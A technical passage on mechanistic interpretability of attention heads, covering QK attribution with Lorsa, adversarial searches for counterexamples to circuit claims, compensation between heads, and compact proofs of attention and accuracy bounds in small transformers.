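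Lorsa also helps with QK attribution, for which transcoder features alone are not enough. With features for the attention layers as well, the residual stream before each QK circuit is a sum of token embeddings, Lorsa outputs, transcoder outputs and error terms. The attention score then splits into terms, one for each pair of query-side and key-side components. Kamath and colleagues got the same kind of split with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, but had to give up the fixed connection weights through MLPs.

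For each Lorsa head in a graph, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists two kinds of contributors to the attention score. A pairwise contributor is one query feature paired with one key feature. A marginal contributor is a single feature, with its effects summed over all partners. In the invented "Aunt Sally" table, the query feature "a name comes next" contributed 1 with one key feature and 4 with the other, so its marginal contribution is 5. As with ordinary heads, the list explains the score at one position on one prompt, but not how that score compares with the scores at other positions.

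Neither Neuronpedia's introduction to the tool nor the announcement reports how closely the combined model reproduces Qwen3-1.7B, or how much of a typical graph runs through error terms. The gap is serious because errors in replaced attention layers can accumulate, as they did when Kamath and colleagues tried multi-token transcoders. Until someone measures these errors, an explanation from QK tracing is a hypothesis about Qwen3 to check by intervening in the original model.

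### Are heads the right unit?

These replacements assume that a head is the wrong unit for describing what attention does. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit* (ICML 2026) tests this assumption on a task whose correct computation is known. Its transformers predict sequences that several independent hidden processes generate together. The ideal solution keeps a separate estimate for each process, and the models store these estimates in perpendicular parts of the residual stream. Each process need not have its own heads, however. Some heads specialise in one process, some share a process with other heads, and some contribute to several. Which of these occurs depends on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training.

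The task determines only the total that all heads together must carry between positions. Suppose two heads each have an OV weight of 1 for one process, and the correct total is 0.8. The heads can reach it with attention weights of 0.8 and 0, 0.4 and 0.4, or 0.1 and 0.7. The paper therefore introduces "effective subspace attention", which combines the attention patterns with the OV circuits to give the total for one part of the stream. This number can match the theoretical prediction even when no single head's pattern makes sense, so a claim about such a model should refer to the total. But the total is still a sum of input-dependent patterns, and its agreement with theory on the sequences the model was built for doesn't guarantee agreement on others.

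For real language models, the evidence that functions are spread across several heads is weaker. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into simpler subcomponents and finds that most of those in the query and key matrices have non-zero weights in every head. The paper treats this as weak evidence of distributed computation, because a weight can be non-zero without doing anything important.

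Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, suspect that some attention functions are spread over several heads, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. This is compatible with a quarter of Lorsa units drawing on several heads, because they count only behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are examined together. The Lorsa unit for "you" would not qualify, because both of the original heads are recognisable induction heads on their own.

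They also doubt that units with a single output direction are always the right replacement. A head that copies whatever it attends to needs many directions, so both Lorsa and multi-token transcoders split it into many units that might make more sense as one. Jermyn and colleagues found groups of features with nearly identical head loadings. The groups varied smoothly in size, with no sign of a natural division between narrow and broad functions.

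It is easier to show that one head has several functions than that one function is spread across several heads, and a head can have several functions without superposition. It can write the output of each function in a different direction, which lets later layers tell the functions apart from that head alone. An MLP neuron writes in a single direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart.

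Some heads seem to have one main function. *Copy Suppression* describes a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of a token when earlier layers predict it and it already appears in the text. Studies of narrow tasks had found that this head systematically lowers the probability of the correct answer. The broader description explains 76.9% of the head's effect across the training distribution. That is a good result for a description of typical behaviour, but a claim about every input would also have to account for the remaining 23.1%.

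HeadVis is a tool for this kind of comparison between narrow and broad data. It shows where a head attends across a large sample of ordinary text, and it can split individual attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. Luger and colleagues used it to re-examine the head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends to the correct option in multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated the head most were multiple-choice questions. It also responds to the relevant content in sentiment classification and in dialogue, through different features in each case. These key features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general function, helping the model repeat content it has marked as relevant, though they have checked only a handful of examples. If an unusual text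 combined two of these tasks, the head might attend to features from one during the other.

Another head attends to the item that does not belong. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as being in one country, with one city from elsewhere. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The pattern was much harder to see on ordinary text. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a", where an earlier head had written Zambia features, with a weight of 0.87. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. The rule from the artificial sentences thus correctly predicts here that the weight is higher for a mismatched country, but it is a poor guide to how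 much higher.

The clearest case of a head with several functions is one that researchers had studied for its role in measuring line width, where it attends from one line break to an earlier one. In ordinary text, it also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning when the tokenizer has split the word, and from the second part of a year to the first, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776. The attributions for individual years paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that followed, as expected if the head handled all years from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues ran every year through the same prompt, they found that the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986.

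## Searching for inputs that break a claim

Suppose the test feature acts on the withholding feature through two heads with OV weights of +3 and −2. A developer who believes the connection weight is never positive can't prove it from these OV weights alone, and will usually find it easier to look for a counterexample first. One text with a positive connection weight refutes the claim, but finding texts with negative weights doesn't prove it.

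### A search procedure

The search needs a quantity to push, so the developer first writes the claim as an inequality:

3A₁(t,s) − 2A₂(t,s) ≤ 0

for every text of at most 20 tokens and all positions t and s where the test feature is active at s. A counterexample is any text on which the first head's attention to s is more than two-thirds of the second head's. The developer should also decide in advance what activation counts as active, and whether the claim concerns the original model or a replacement model. Otherwise it is too easy to argue a counterexample away. The search then has four stages:

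1. Run the model on ordinary texts that activate the test feature, and note where the left side is largest.
2. Vary those texts. Change the wording, the order of the items, the length and the language, and add words that the QK coefficients favour as rivals for either head's attention.
3. Optimise the most promising texts. The gradient with respect to each token's embedding gives a rough estimate of which substitutions would raise the left side. Run the model on the best candidates, keep the one that does most, and repeat.
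4. If the claim is about the effect of changing a feature, change it in the original model and let all attention patterns respond.

The attention weight is a poor target for the optimiser. If a head puts 0.999 of its attention on one position, raising another position's score by 1 only lowers this to 0.997, so the gradient is close to zero even though raising the score by 7 would split the attention about equally. Optimising the difference between the two attention scores and checking the inequality afterwards works better.

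The optimiser may also switch off the test feature, so that the claim no longer covers the text, or produce a token sequence that the tokenizer would never generate from written text. Even a valid result can look like gibberish, in which case it refutes a claim about all texts of 20 tokens but not one about texts that people would plausibly write.

### Different prompts, different circuits

The second stage matters mainly because a model can do the same task in different ways. A common test case is indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, built 3,000 such sentences from 15 wordings and both orders of the names. They traced a separate circuit for each sentence that the model completed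 correctly.

Their method, ACC++, works on the original model and needs only one run per prompt. For a head that attends from position t to position s, it proceeds as follows:

1. A singular value decomposition splits the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one on the query side and one on the key side.
2. Every combination of an earlier component and a direction is a candidate signal. It consists of what that component wrote along that direction.
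3. The method estimates how much each signal adds to the attention weight after the softmax. A signal that raises all positions equally therefore gets no credit, whereas QK attribution would list it as a contribution to the score.
4. It removes signals, largest first, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. For these sentences the threshold was 2.5 divided by the number of positions the head can see, or 0.125 for 20 positions.

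The removed signals explain why the head attended to s. Repeating the steps for the heads that wrote those signals gives the circuit.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups by the order of the names, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by wording instead. Gemma 2 2B showed neither pattern clearly. Someone testing a claim about a new model therefore can't tell in advance which variations will matter.

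One head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small copies the recipient's name to the output whether that name comes first or second, but it relies on different signals in each case. When the recipient comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and the layer-9 head responds to that mark. When the recipient comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The signals that reach its query side in the two cases have a negative cosine similarity. A developer who tested only sentences like "Jack and Kelly" would never encounter a text that disrupts the more general cues.

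These descriptions come from a language model, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. In a larger sample, 63% of GPT-2 small's signals and 31% of Gemma's had a description that passed a statistical test. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

The researchers traced another 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits for all four languages used mostly the same heads and MLPs, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. A claim about only which heads are involved could therefore still hold when the prompts are translated, even if a claim about feature pairs does not.

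Differences between circuits can also come from the method that finds them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the tokens were and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different but worked about equally well when exchanged. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules, so the tests can tell mechanisms apart. However, the tests did not cover features inside a component, which is where the difference in GPT-2 small's layer-9 head lies.

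*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports two groups of sentence templates for subject–verb agreement whose circuits in GPT-2 small hardly overlap. Given the result of Makou and colleagues, low overlap alone is weak evidence of two mechanisms. Stronger evidence is a circuit that fails on the other group's prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this for 136 pairs of prompt variants, measuring faithfulness, which is how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first entity in a prompt scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth entity. For arithmetic and one other task, the paper found no sign that changing the wording brings in a new mechanism.

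Varying a text within one template can be enough to find failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the worst case as well as the average for three published circuits. They combined 1,000 texts with 1,000 replacement texts. For each combination, they ran the model on the first text but gave everything outside the circuit the values it had on the second, then compared the output with the full model's by KL divergence.

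| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Next parameter in Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year ("The war lasted from …") | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The sentences on which the indirect-object circuit did worst often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The dataset contains only eight objects, so the circuit might do even worse on others. The year circuit did best, and its most likely prediction matched the model's even in the ten worst cases. Some of the divergence comes from the replacement texts, which uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso mixed more freely than the original studies had. Seven of the ten worst cases for Python documentation used the same replacement text. They found all these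 failures by random sampling, without any optimisation.

### Simplified heads on unfamiliar inputs

One can search on a simplified version of a head, which is faster to run and easier to understand. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested how far one can trust such versions. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on 200,000 sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the second-layer head has to find the most recent bracket still open. The trained models were perfect on new sequences with familiar nesting structures, nearly perfect on unfamiliar structures, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

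The researchers then simplified the second-layer head by keeping only four dimensions of its 32-dimensional queries and keys. The simplified model made almost all the same predictions as the original on familiar structures. On unfamiliar structures its predictions differed considerably, although the original was still nearly always right. The simplified queries and keys seemed to preserve whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth but to lose finer distinctions.

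Another simplification made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position. The simplified head matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. A search on a simplified head can therefore find failures that the real head doesn't have and miss real ones.

The gap also appeared in four-layer models trained on Java code. For one head, probably an induction head, the researchers kept only 16 of the 64 dimensions of the queries and keys. Where the original model had correctly predicted part of a repeated word, the prediction stayed the same in 75% of cases in Java and in as few as 61% in programming languages the model had not seen. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference, so an unfamiliar input doesn't always expose the gap.

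The researchers say that fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but a weakly represented property could still be lost. Transcoders and Lorsa heads are also simplifications trained on a sample of text. If a claim is about the original model, a counterexample found in a replacement refutes the claim only if it also holds in the original.

### Compensation between heads

A search can also go wrong because other heads respond to the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer makes another increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by comparing the expected drop in the correct token's logit with the actual drop. If a head adds 0.5 to that logit but removing the head lowers it by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3.

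Compensation may also explain why Kamath and colleagues could change fewer heads in their "Aunt Sally" experiment after freezing the attention patterns of the others, though they have not tested this in detail.

Suppose an earlier head carries a name with an attention weight of 0.8, a later head carries it with an attention weight of 0.1, and both have an OV weight of 5 (the numbers are invented). The total push is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. Removing a key feature lowers the earlier head's attention weight to 0.1. If the later head is frozen, the total push drops to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the later head is free to respond and its attention weight rises to 0.7, the total push is 0.5 + 3.5 = 4. The frozen test would suggest that removing the feature almost stops the name from getting through, even though the later head makes up for most of the loss when it isn't frozen.

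*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that compensating components don't switch on when something breaks. In four language models that judge statements true or false, the paper identifies one or two MLP neurons that carry 53% to 57% of the signal for the verdict. The researchers reduced this signal in steps and measured what other components then contributed to the verdict. Within the normal range of activations, the contribution was close to a straight line:

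contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it is gone, and −1 when the signal from the opposite statement replaces it. A component with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1, +1 and +3 at these points. It opposes the signal throughout, so its contribution rises when the signal is removed, which can look like compensation for the loss. Of 81 directions in the models' weights that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Seven of the ten heads tested in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit also had negative slopes, while the other three did not follow the rule.

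If this is right, a text on which the main signal happens to be weak would also produce compensation, without anyone disabling a component. A small change should also be enough to reveal a compensating component, although the relationship is no longer linear once λ goes below −1. The experiments measured contributions to the output, so they don't show whether the later heads in the "Aunt Sally" case changed their attention in the same gradual way.

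Whether freezing the attention patterns matters depends on the claim. It makes no difference for the inequality in A₁ and A₂, because each text has its own recorded patterns, and any text that breaks the inequality is a counterexample. It does matter for the claim that raising the test feature never raises the withholding feature, because the patterns can change with the test feature. A test with frozen patterns can then pass when the claim is false or fail when it is true, so only a test with unfrozen patterns can settle the claim.

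### What a failed search is worth

If the texts are independent random samples, a failed search can be used to estimate a limit on how common counterexamples are. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many samples are needed to bound a percentile. With 1,049 samples, the value at the sample's 99.5th percentile is, with at least 95% confidence, no lower than the true 99th percentile. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes about 31,000 samples. If a developer computes this second bound for the connection weight and it is negative, then, with the same confidence, at most one text in a thousand breaks the claim. That could still be 10,000 texts in ten million. Estimating the frequency of counterexamples much rarer than the samples can show requires further assumptions.

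Researchers can easily overestimate how many of their test inputs are independent. The circuit study built its million combinations from 1,000 texts and 1,000 replacements, and it suggests counting them as only 1,000 samples. Similarly, a developer who generates 100,000 prompts from 15 templates tests those templates thoroughly but learns little about other templates.

An optimised search gives no such percentage, because its texts are not a random sample. Its value depends on how often it finds counterexamples that exist, which the developer can measure on claims already known to be false. For instance, the developer could choose 20 pairs of features whose connection weight is positive on a few rare texts, withhold those texts, and run the search. If it finds counterexamples for 19 of the pairs, then finding none for the real claim is fairly good evidence that the claim is true, but if it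 finds them for only three, finding none is little evidence. Even a good result applies only to counterexamples about as hard to find as the ones in the trial.

The search also gives the developer the highest value it found for the connection weight. If that is −0.4, the true maximum lies between −0.4 and the +3 that the OV weights allow. Further searching can only raise the lower bound, so the developer needs a proof to reduce the upper bound.

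## Proving bounds on attention in a small transformer

A tighter upper bound on a connection through attention requires a proof about where the head attends. Researchers have done this for very small transformers, where one can follow every step from the weights to the guarantee.

### How large a score gap has to be

If a head can see n positions and the score at one of them exceeds each of the other n − 1 scores by at least g, each rival's term in the softmax is at most e^(−g) times the leader's. The leading position therefore receives at least

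1 / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−g))

of the attention. It receives exactly this much when every rival is exactly g below it, so g and n alone allow no better guarantee.

To guarantee an attention weight of 0.9, g must be at least ln(9(n − 1)):

| Positions the head can see | Gap needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 |
| 101 | 6.8 |
| 10,001 | 11.4 |
| 100,001 | 13.7 |

Under softmax, having ten times as many competing positions adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the score gap needed to keep the same attention weight on one position, so the required gap grows slowly but without limit. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) contrasts this with α-entmax, an alternative to softmax that can set attention weights to exactly zero. With α = 2, a position whose score is at least 1 higher than every other gets all the attention, however many others there are.

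Trained heads may not have gaps this large. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) ran the language model Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured each head's spread, the difference between its highest and lowest score. The average was 5.7. A head with that spread could put at most 7% of its attention on one of 4,000 positions, and 0.3% on one of 100,001, even if every other position had the lowest score. Some heads had much larger spreads, and the largest, 14.8, would allow 96% on one of 100,001 positions.

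Veličković and colleagues also prove that this limit eventually applies to every head. If the input vectors come from a finite set, a transformer's attention scores stay between two fixed values however long the input is, so the largest attention weight must shrink towards zero as the input grows. A claim that a head always puts 0.9 of its attention on one position is therefore false for such a model unless it also limits the length of the text.

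*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) defines the margin as the intended position's lowest possible score minus the highest possible score of any rival. If the margin is positive, it can serve as g for a claim about many inputs. The margin may understate the smallest gap, because the two extreme scores can come from different inputs. For example, suppose the intended position and its best rival score 10 and 5 on one text, and 4 and 0 on another. The gaps are 5 and 4, but the margin is 4 − 5 = −1, so it guarantees nothing. A better proof would split the inputs into groups and compute a margin for each.

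### Models that find the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked through a complete example with transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and have to output the largest. Each model has one layer with one attention head, a residual stream of 32 dimensions, and no MLP or normalisation. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, and each model saw less than 2.5% of them in training. The researchers trained 151 models from different random seeds, which on average answered 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

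The model reads its answer off at the last position, so only the last number acts as a query. The whole computation fits into five tables that one can calculate from the weights:

- The QK table gives the attention score for each pair of last number and attended number (64 × 64 entries).
- A second score table gives the effect of the attended number's position (64 × 4).
- The OV table gives the effect of attending to a number on the logit of each possible answer (64 × 64).
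- A second output table gives the effect of the attended position on those logits (4 × 64).
- The direct table gives the effect of the last number on the logits through the residual stream, without attention (64 × 64).

Together they contain 12,800 numbers.

The QK table is nearly rank one, which means that each entry is approximately the product of one value for its row and one for its column. A singular value decomposition splits a table into rank-one parts in order of size, and the first part of this table is about 620 times as large as the second. In the first part, the row value is almost the same for every query, so the score hardly depends on the last number in the sequence. The column value rises steadily with the attended number. On average, the score increases by 1.236 when the attended number increases by 1, so a number gets about e^1.236 = 3.44 times as much attention as the next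 smaller one.

Position has little influence on the score. Its contributions average 0.31 in size, and the models were just as accurate when Gross and colleagues set them to zero. The OV table mostly copies. Attending to a number raises that number's logit by about 22 more than it raises the average other logit. Another logit sometimes rises more, but only for the smallest numbers, up to about 6. Only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences are made up entirely of numbers from 0 to 6.

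The model thus attends most to the largest number and copies it.

### The hardest sequences for the head

The attention bound tells us how well this method works when the numbers are close together. The hardest case is one maximum with three rivals just below it, as in 40, 39, 39, 39. With the average step of 1.236, the maximum receives

1 / (1 + 3 e^(−1.236)) = 0.53

The other three tokens share the remaining 0.47 of the attention. The maximum receives 0.80 if they are two steps below it and 0.93 if they are three steps below.

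An attention weight of 0.53 is barely enough. Copying adds about 22 × 0.53 to the logit for 40 and about 22 × 0.47 to the logit for 39, so the correct answer leads by only about 1.5, while a typical entry in the direct table is about 2.5 in size. That table mainly favours larger numbers, whatever the last number is, which helps the correct answer here, but details that don't matter on most sequences can still determine the output on this one.

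The figure of 0.53 is also not a proved bound, because it is based on an average gap of 1.236. Some steps in a given model may be smaller, and position also affects the scores. If position lowered the score of the maximum by 0.31 and raised the rivals' scores by 0.31, the gap would shrink to 0.62 and the attention weight to 0.38. To prove a bound for a particular model, we would have to go through its two score tables and use the smallest gap for each combination of last number and maximum. The tables have 4,096 and 256 entries, so a computer can do this almost instantly, and the result would hold for all 16.8 million sequences.

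### Proving accuracy without trying every sequence

Gross and colleagues prove bounds on accuracy, which depends on the OV and direct tables as well as on attention. Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given the weights of any model with this architecture, never returns a number above the model's true accuracy. The second is a record of running that program on one model's weights. The record is by far the longer part, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

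The simplest program runs the model on every sequence. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of the model and gives the exact accuracy, 0.9992 on average, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (1.4 × 10¹⁴) operations. At the other extreme, a program that always returns zero is also valid, because accuracy can't be negative, but its bound is vacuous.

The second proof, called cubic, uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. A weighted average is never worse than its worst element, but this bound alone proves an accuracy of only 0%, because it allows for a head that ignores the maximum altogether. A useful proof has to track how much attention can go to the other numbers instead of the maximum.

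Gross and colleagues do this with "pure sequences", which contain at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number, and one other number smaller than the maximum. Take the sequence 10, 25, 40, 12. The maximum is 40 and the last number is 12, which leaves two places for other numbers. Filling both with the same one gives two pure sequences:

- 10, 10, 40, 12
- 25, 25, 40, 12

If the model answers 40 for both of these, it also answers 40 for the original sequence.

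Leaving position aside, the reason is short. Pick any wrong answer, and let v_t be its lead over the correct answer in the OV table when the head attends to number t. Let a_t be the attention score of t. The head's contribution to the wrong answer's lead is then

L = (sum of v_t e^(a_t)) / (sum of e^(a_t))

where both sums run over the four places. Multiplying by the denominator and moving everything to one side gives

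sum of (v_t − L) e^(a_t) = 0

We now hold L at this value and change the numbers in the free places. Each place contributes its own term to the sum, independently of the others, so the sum can't fall if we fill both free places with whichever of the two numbers has the larger term. If the sum is zero or more, the new sequence gives the wrong answer a lead of at least L. The direct table adds the same amount in both cases, because the last number hasn't changed. So one of the pure sequences gives the wrong answer at least as large a lead as the mixed one does.

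A number's contribution to the wrong answer is the lead it would give that answer multiplied by its share of the attention, so a number that would give a smaller lead can contribute more. A number that would give the wrong answer a lead of 20 but gets only 0.01 of the attention contributes 0.2, while one that would give it a lead of 10 and gets 0.2 of the attention contributes 2.

Gross and colleagues handle position by assuming the least favourable order of the numbers and the worst value for position's effect on the output, whatever the head attends to. These assumptions slightly lower the accuracy that the proof can guarantee, but they keep the number of cases small. There are only about 87,000 ways to choose a maximum, a last number and a smaller third number, and for each one the proof considers a few different numbers of copies. On average, the cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of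 0.953 and takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force.

### Assuming the worst about the rest

In shorter proofs, the program can't check every combination of three numbers. These proofs rely more on the explanation of how the model works, and each part of the model that the explanation doesn't describe exactly needs its own bound.

Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation, replacing the parts of the model it doesn't cover, for instance with their average values. Gross and colleagues instead give those parts the values that would do the most damage, which they call "pessimal ablation". If the model still answers correctly under this ablation, it must also answer correctly with the real values.

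Their sub-cubic proofs apply it in several places, one of which concerns the third number. Since attention rises with the size of a number, all numbers well below the maximum get little attention, and the proof doesn't need to examine each one separately. Gross and colleagues choose a minimum distance from the maximum and use the most harmful OV entry among all numbers at least that far below it. If a sequence contains another number closer to the maximum than this, they count the model's answer as wrong. This lowers the accuracy bound considerably, since 6.1% of all sequences contain a number exactly one below the maximum, and 11.9% contain one within two steps of it.

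They also treat the direct table separately. They find the worst effect that any last number could have and assume it in every case, rather than checking every last number with every maximum.

Adding two separate worst cases can give a far too pessimistic bound, because the two may never occur together. Suppose two quantities both depend on the maximum. For one maximum, the first quantity is 0 and the second is 10 or 11. For another, the first is 10 and the second is 0 or 1. The total is always at least 10, but adding the separate minimums gives a bound of 0.

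Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss with the "mean+diff trick". They subtract the average of the second quantity from it, add that average to the first quantity, and then take the minimum of each. In the example, the averages are 10.5 and 0.5, so the first quantity becomes 10.5 in both cases, and the remainder of the second is at least −0.5. The bound is now 10.5 − 0.5 = 10, which is exact. In the sub-cubic proof, this trick raises the guaranteed accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

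Other versions replace the QK table, the direct table or both with a rank-one approximation and bound the remainder. Some use a crude bound, and others use a careful one that depends only on how much the remainder varies within each row, since adding the same amount to a whole row changes neither the attention pattern nor the answer. The results below are averages over the 151 models, and the operation counts are estimates rounded to the nearest power of two.

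| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Rank-one QK table, careful limit | 2²² | 0.675 |
| Rank-one QK table, crude limit | 2²² | 0.284 |
| Rank-one direct table, careful limit | 2²¹ | 0.633 |
| Both tables, careful limit | 2²¹ | 0.610 |
| Both tables, crude limit | 2²² | 0.0000034 |
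| Both tables, with the cheapest limit for the QK table | 2²¹ | 0.283 |

Using the crude limit for both tables leaves a guarantee for only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. The rank-one proofs need no less computation than the plain sub-cubic proof at this size, though they would in larger models. None of the proofs reduces the computation for the OV table. Gross and colleagues know that this table copies numbers but not how the weights do so, so every program has to multiply the table out in full.

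The bounds reflect how well the explanation fits a particular model. Among the proofs that approximate the QK table with the crude limit, models whose table was closer to rank one had higher guaranteed accuracies, and this relationship explained about 41% of the variation between models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation, because a good explanation should make the bound tighter, the proof shorter, or both.

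### A guaranteed share of the sequences

A guaranteed accuracy of 0.953 means that the model provably answers at least 95.3% of the 16,777,216 sequences correctly. The cubic proof doesn't establish whether the model answers the other sequences, about 790,000, correctly, but an average model fails on only about 13,000.

Because the proofs work case by case, they show which groups of sequences the guarantee covers. If every case in a group passes, the model is proven to output the maximum for every sequence in that group. Gross and colleagues point out that this makes it possible to compute a guarantee for any distribution over the valid sequences, not just the uniform one. But the guaranteed accuracy is zero if an adversary chooses only sequences that the proof leaves undecided.

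Gross and colleagues trained a further 604 models on variations of the task, including versions with 5, 10 and 20 numbers. With numbers from 0 to 63, the cubic proof guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% for these three lengths, in under two minutes. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The method can therefore cover sets of inputs too large to test one by one. However, a high guaranteed accuracy can still leave out precisely the sequences on which attention fails.

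In a sequence of 20 numbers with one 40 and nineteen 39s, the 40 would receive only 0.15 of the attention if the score also rose by 1.236 per step in that model, and the model would very likely answer 39. Models trained on longer sequences may have larger steps, but the table of needed gaps shows how quickly the requirement grows. Sequences like this are so rare among the 64²⁰ possible ones that they have almost no effect on accuracy. A developer who needs to claim that a model never fails would therefore have to prove that every group of sequences passes, because a high overall accuracy doesn't rule out rare failures.

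The guarantee also applies to exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. Proving that rounding makes no difference takes an additional argument, which Gross and colleagues consider feasible but leave to future work.

### Why a single layer makes this possible

The proofs depend on a finite table of scores. With one layer, the residual stream that the head reads at each position contains only the embeddings of the number and its position. The score for a given last number and attended number is therefore the same in every sequence, apart from the small effect of position. The other numbers affect the attention weight only through the softmax, which the proofs handle using the pure sequences.

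A second layer would read the output of the first, which depends on all four numbers. The second layer's attention scores would no longer fit into a table with one row and one column per number. An MLP or normalisation before the second head would complicate the scores further.

Ataei gives a more general account of what makes such problems easy or hard. The task is to find the highest value that one head's output can reach in a chosen direction, given a set of allowed inputs. An algorithm can find the exact answer efficiently if each position can hold only tokens from a list, or if the query is fixed and the keys vary within simple shapes such as boxes. But if the query also varies, and the vectors can take any value within boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens, so probably no algorithm solves all cases efficiently. The difficulty comes from multiplying a varying query by varying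 keys, not from the softmax.

Inexact bounds are still possible in that case. Ataei tested a new method on all the heads of GPT-2 small, allowing changes to the normalised vectors that each head reads. For every head, the method gave tighter bounds than a standard method, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These bounds are guaranteed only in a region around one particular input, whereas those of Gross and colleagues cover every sequence their models can receive.

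### Modular addition and group operations

Two follow-up projects applied the same approach to networks with nonlinear neurons. In both, the attention pattern doesn't depend on the input at all.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. They fixed the attention weights on the two numbers at ½ in all four heads, which left the MLP as the only hard part. Earlier work had found that such models represent each number as an angle. Attention averages these representations, which produces half the sum of the angles, and the MLP has to double it. Nobody had explained how the MLP does this, except by running it on every input.

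Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. For inputs a and b, a possible answer c, and a frequency k that the model has learned,

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. The right side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron responds at one value of φ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, as in the usual way of approximating an integral by hand.

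This lets them bound the error without trying any inputs. After they separate off a linear part, which they can handle directly, the slope of the curve is at most 2. This limits the error of each rectangle to an amount that depends on the rectangle's width and its neuron's position. Adding up these amounts takes one pass over the neurons, and the total bounds the error for every a, b and c.

For the four frequencies of Yip and colleagues' main model, the proved bounds on the error were between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral, while the real errors were between 3% and 5%. The bounds are below 100%, so they are not vacuous, but in most cases they are more than ten times the real error. Yip and colleagues attribute this gap to errors in neighbouring regions that partly cancel, and they do not know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently. They trained 151 models, and in 100 of them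 every neuron read and wrote the same main frequency, as the explanation requires.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer and no attention. It learns to combine two elements of a group, a set with a multiplication-like operation. Their main example is the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other. There are 14,400 possible input pairs.

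Their proof has three steps:

1. They build an idealised network that follows their explanation exactly. Because of its symmetry, the correct answer wins by the same amount on every input, so running it once is enough to find that amount.
2. They compute a limit on how far the real network's logits can be from those of the idealised one.
3. If the correct answer's lead in the idealised network is larger than this limit, the real network must give the correct answer too.

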